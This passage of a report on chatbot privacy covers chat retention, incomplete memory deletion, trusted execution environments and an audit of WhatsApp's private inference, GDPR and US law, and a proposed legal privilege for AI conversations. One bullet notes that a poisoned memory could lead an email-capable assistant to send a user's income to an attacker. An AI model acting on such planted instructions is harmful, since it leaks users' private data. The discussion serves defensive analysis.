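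Providers usually keep a copy of temporary chats for a while. Anthropic keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days by default and doesn't train on them, according to *Use incognito chats*. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them, though human reviewers may still read some to protect users and the public. If a user with the Keep activity setting off sends feedback, Google may also collect their last 24 hours of chats and keep what it reviews for up to three years.

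Deletion is also less complete than the word suggests:

| What the user does | What remains |
|---|---|
| Deletes a Claude chat | Memory entries that came from it |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT | The original chat, file or email |
| Turns off ChatGPT's Memory | Past chats, which can supply new memories if Memory goes back on |
| Deletes Gemini activity | Chats that reviewers have already seen, for up to three years, and data that other services received |
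| Deletes a detail from Meta AI's memory | Recent chats, which may lead the assistant to mention the detail again |

Claude's current rule is worse than its old one in one respect. Under the older memory system, which some business accounts still use, deleting a conversation also removed it from Claude's memory, normally within 24 hours. The new system lets people read and edit each topic separately, but after deleting a chat, they have to find and remove the memory entry themselves.

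Providers should offer a one-step way to delete a chat and everything derived from it, and list what they can't remove. Some users would otherwise lose a useful preference by accident, so providers should first show which memories would be deleted.

### Limiting what the provider can read

Every setting described so far depends on the provider keeping its promises. Running the model on the user's device avoids this because the conversation doesn't have to reach a server. However, a phone can run only a fairly small model. Web searches and emails still leave the device, and a former partner who can unlock the phone can still read what is on it.

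Ordinary end-to-end encryption, which protects messages between two people, is hard to apply to chatbots. The provider's model has to read a message to answer it, so the provider is one of the endpoints. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) adds that features such as long-term memory need continuing access to the data.

Confidential computing is a partial solution, in which the model runs inside a **trusted execution environment**, a part of a server's hardware that shields its contents from the server's owner. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how a user's device can check this environment. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code it is running. The device compares the attestation with published fingerprints of the approved code, then encrypts the message so that only that environment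 can decrypt it.

Meta launched a service of this kind in May 2026. *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises that nobody, including Meta, can read an Incognito Chat, and that the company doesn't save the conversation. The underlying system was already running in WhatsApp, where security researchers at Trail of Bits examined it before launch. Their *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious.

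One flaw let a malicious insider load extra code after the hardware had fingerprinted the software, so the certificate would look valid while the extra code copied every message. Another meant that an attacker who broke into a protected machine once could reuse its certificate and keys on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed both. Of the 28 problems, it fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four before launch, and it chose not to fix eight minor ones. The auditors concluded that the approach can work, but that similar mistakes are likely elsewhere.

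Even a sound version leaves several things exposed:

- The conversation is readable on the user's phone, and anyone who sees it there can take a screenshot.
- Attackers with physical access to the server may be able to defeat the hardware.
- Outsiders need reliable public records to check which code ran. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) describes a security firm's finding that the 40 sets of records it examined had either never advanced past their starting point or never started. This casts doubt on the checking system, but it doesn't show that Meta could read any chats.
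- The hardware protects whatever the approved code does. If an assistant in such a system could send email, a poisoned memory could still make it send the illustrator's income to an attacker.

Meta's design discards the conversation when the session ends, which makes the assistant less useful because it can't draw on that conversation later, for example to help with next month's invoices.

Other companies are following. Sudhanshu K (2026) reports in *Brave adds end-to-end encryption for Leo AI chats* that Brave has added encrypted chats to its Leo assistant for one model, and Miller reports that OpenAI was testing the approach in November 2026. OpenAI had earlier included encryption on the user's device and automated safety checks in its long-term plan. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, are more sceptical about adding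 AI to private messaging, where people expect only the participants to see what they write. For someone who is already talking to an AI company, a protected chat is plainly better than an ordinary stored one.

### What the law requires

Under the **data minimisation** principle of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Article 25 makes this the required default for how much data a company collects and how long it keeps it. The weakness is that the company writes the purpose itself. Keeping the illustrator's diagnosis for a year isn't necessary for answering one question about tax, but it might seem necessary for "a personal assistant that knows you".

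Article 9 gives stronger protection to **special-category data**, which includes health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. A company may process this data only under a listed exception, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that data can qualify even if it reveals such a fact only indirectly. The case concerned a partner's name that could disclose someone's sexual orientation. The same reasoning could cover much of what a model infers from a chat.

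Google's privacy notice gives consent as the legal basis for Memory in the EU and UK, and "legitimate interests" for improving its models. Consent under the GDPR requires a clear action by the user, so a box ticked in advance doesn't count. But Memory is on by default in Britain, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports the same for the rest of Europe. These statements are hard to reconcile unless Google asks people to agree before Memory starts. The exceptions in Article 9 that allow companies to use health data don't include legitimate interests, so a company that trains on health chats needs another justification.

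The US has no equivalent federal law for consumer chats, which HIPAA generally doesn't cover. OpenAI and Anthropic set stricter defaults where HIPAA does apply, so a patient's diagnosis gets a more cautious default when a clinic's receptionist enters it than when the patient does at home. OpenAI turns its improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and tells customers not to enter patient information while it is on. Anthropic doesn't offer memory to organisations with HIPAA agreements.

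Other American rules fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises, as it did in 2023 against BetterHelp, a therapy service that had shared users' health data with advertisers. Washington State's My Health My Data Act requires consent to collect more health data than a requested service needs, and it covers health information that software infers.

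State laws on companion chatbots mostly address dangers other than self-disclosure. California's, in force since January 2026, requires operators to make clear that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. New York has similar requirements, including repeated reminders during long conversations. Neither law deals much with memory or training. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots goes further on privacy by restricting the sale or sharing of what users type and barring companies from using it to target most advertising.

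The table separates these duties from this section's recommendations.

| Recommendation | Binding in the EU | Binding in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before starting memory | Only if the company relies on consent | No general duty |
| Ask before keeping health details | Usually, unless another Article 9 exception applies | In some states |
| Label each memory with its source and date | No, but people can request a copy of their data | No general duty |
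| Delete old chats automatically | Companies can't keep data longer than necessary, but the GDPR sets no number of days | No general federal limit |
| Make training and advertising opt-in | Depends on the data and legal basis. People can always object to direct marketing. | Mostly no, with exceptions such as Utah's |
| Require approval to send data after reading untrusted text | No specific rule, but security must suit the risk | No specific rule |

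### A legal privilege for AI conversations

None of these rules reliably keeps a chat out of court. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed an "AI privilege" that would. Barczentewicz's *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* quotes him as arguing that talking to an "AI doctor or AI lawyer" deserves as much protection as talking to a human one. The privilege remains a proposal, and the judge in *Heppner* applied the existing rules.

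The argument has some force. In 1996 the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy because patients won't speak frankly if a court might hear what they said. Someone who confides in a chatbot because they can't afford therapy may have the same need for frankness, and it seems unfair to protect only people who can pay.

The argument for a legal privilege covering chatbot conversations depends on people holding back without one, but many users already tell assistants their secrets without realising that a court could obtain them. Therapists and lawyers accept duties in return for the privilege and can lose their licences for breaking those duties, while a chatbot company may train on the conversation or use it to choose advertisements.

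OpenAI has its own interest in a legal privilege for chats, which could have spared it some of the burden of producing them in the New York Times case. A badly written law could also let the company withhold evidence against itself. If a family claims that a chatbot encouraged a relative's suicide, the transcript may be their best evidence, so the right to withhold it should belong to the user or the user's family and never to the provider.

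The hardest problem is deciding which chats a privilege should cover. Covering every chat would protect requests for soup recipes and plans for fraud, although existing privileges already exclude conversations seeking help with a crime. A narrower law could protect only conversations in which someone seeks medical, psychological or legal help, on services that don't use those conversations for training or advertising and that let staff read them only in emergencies. This would give companies a reason to offer more private defaults. The illustrator's request for a tax letter probably wouldn't qualify, but a later conversation about living with MS might.
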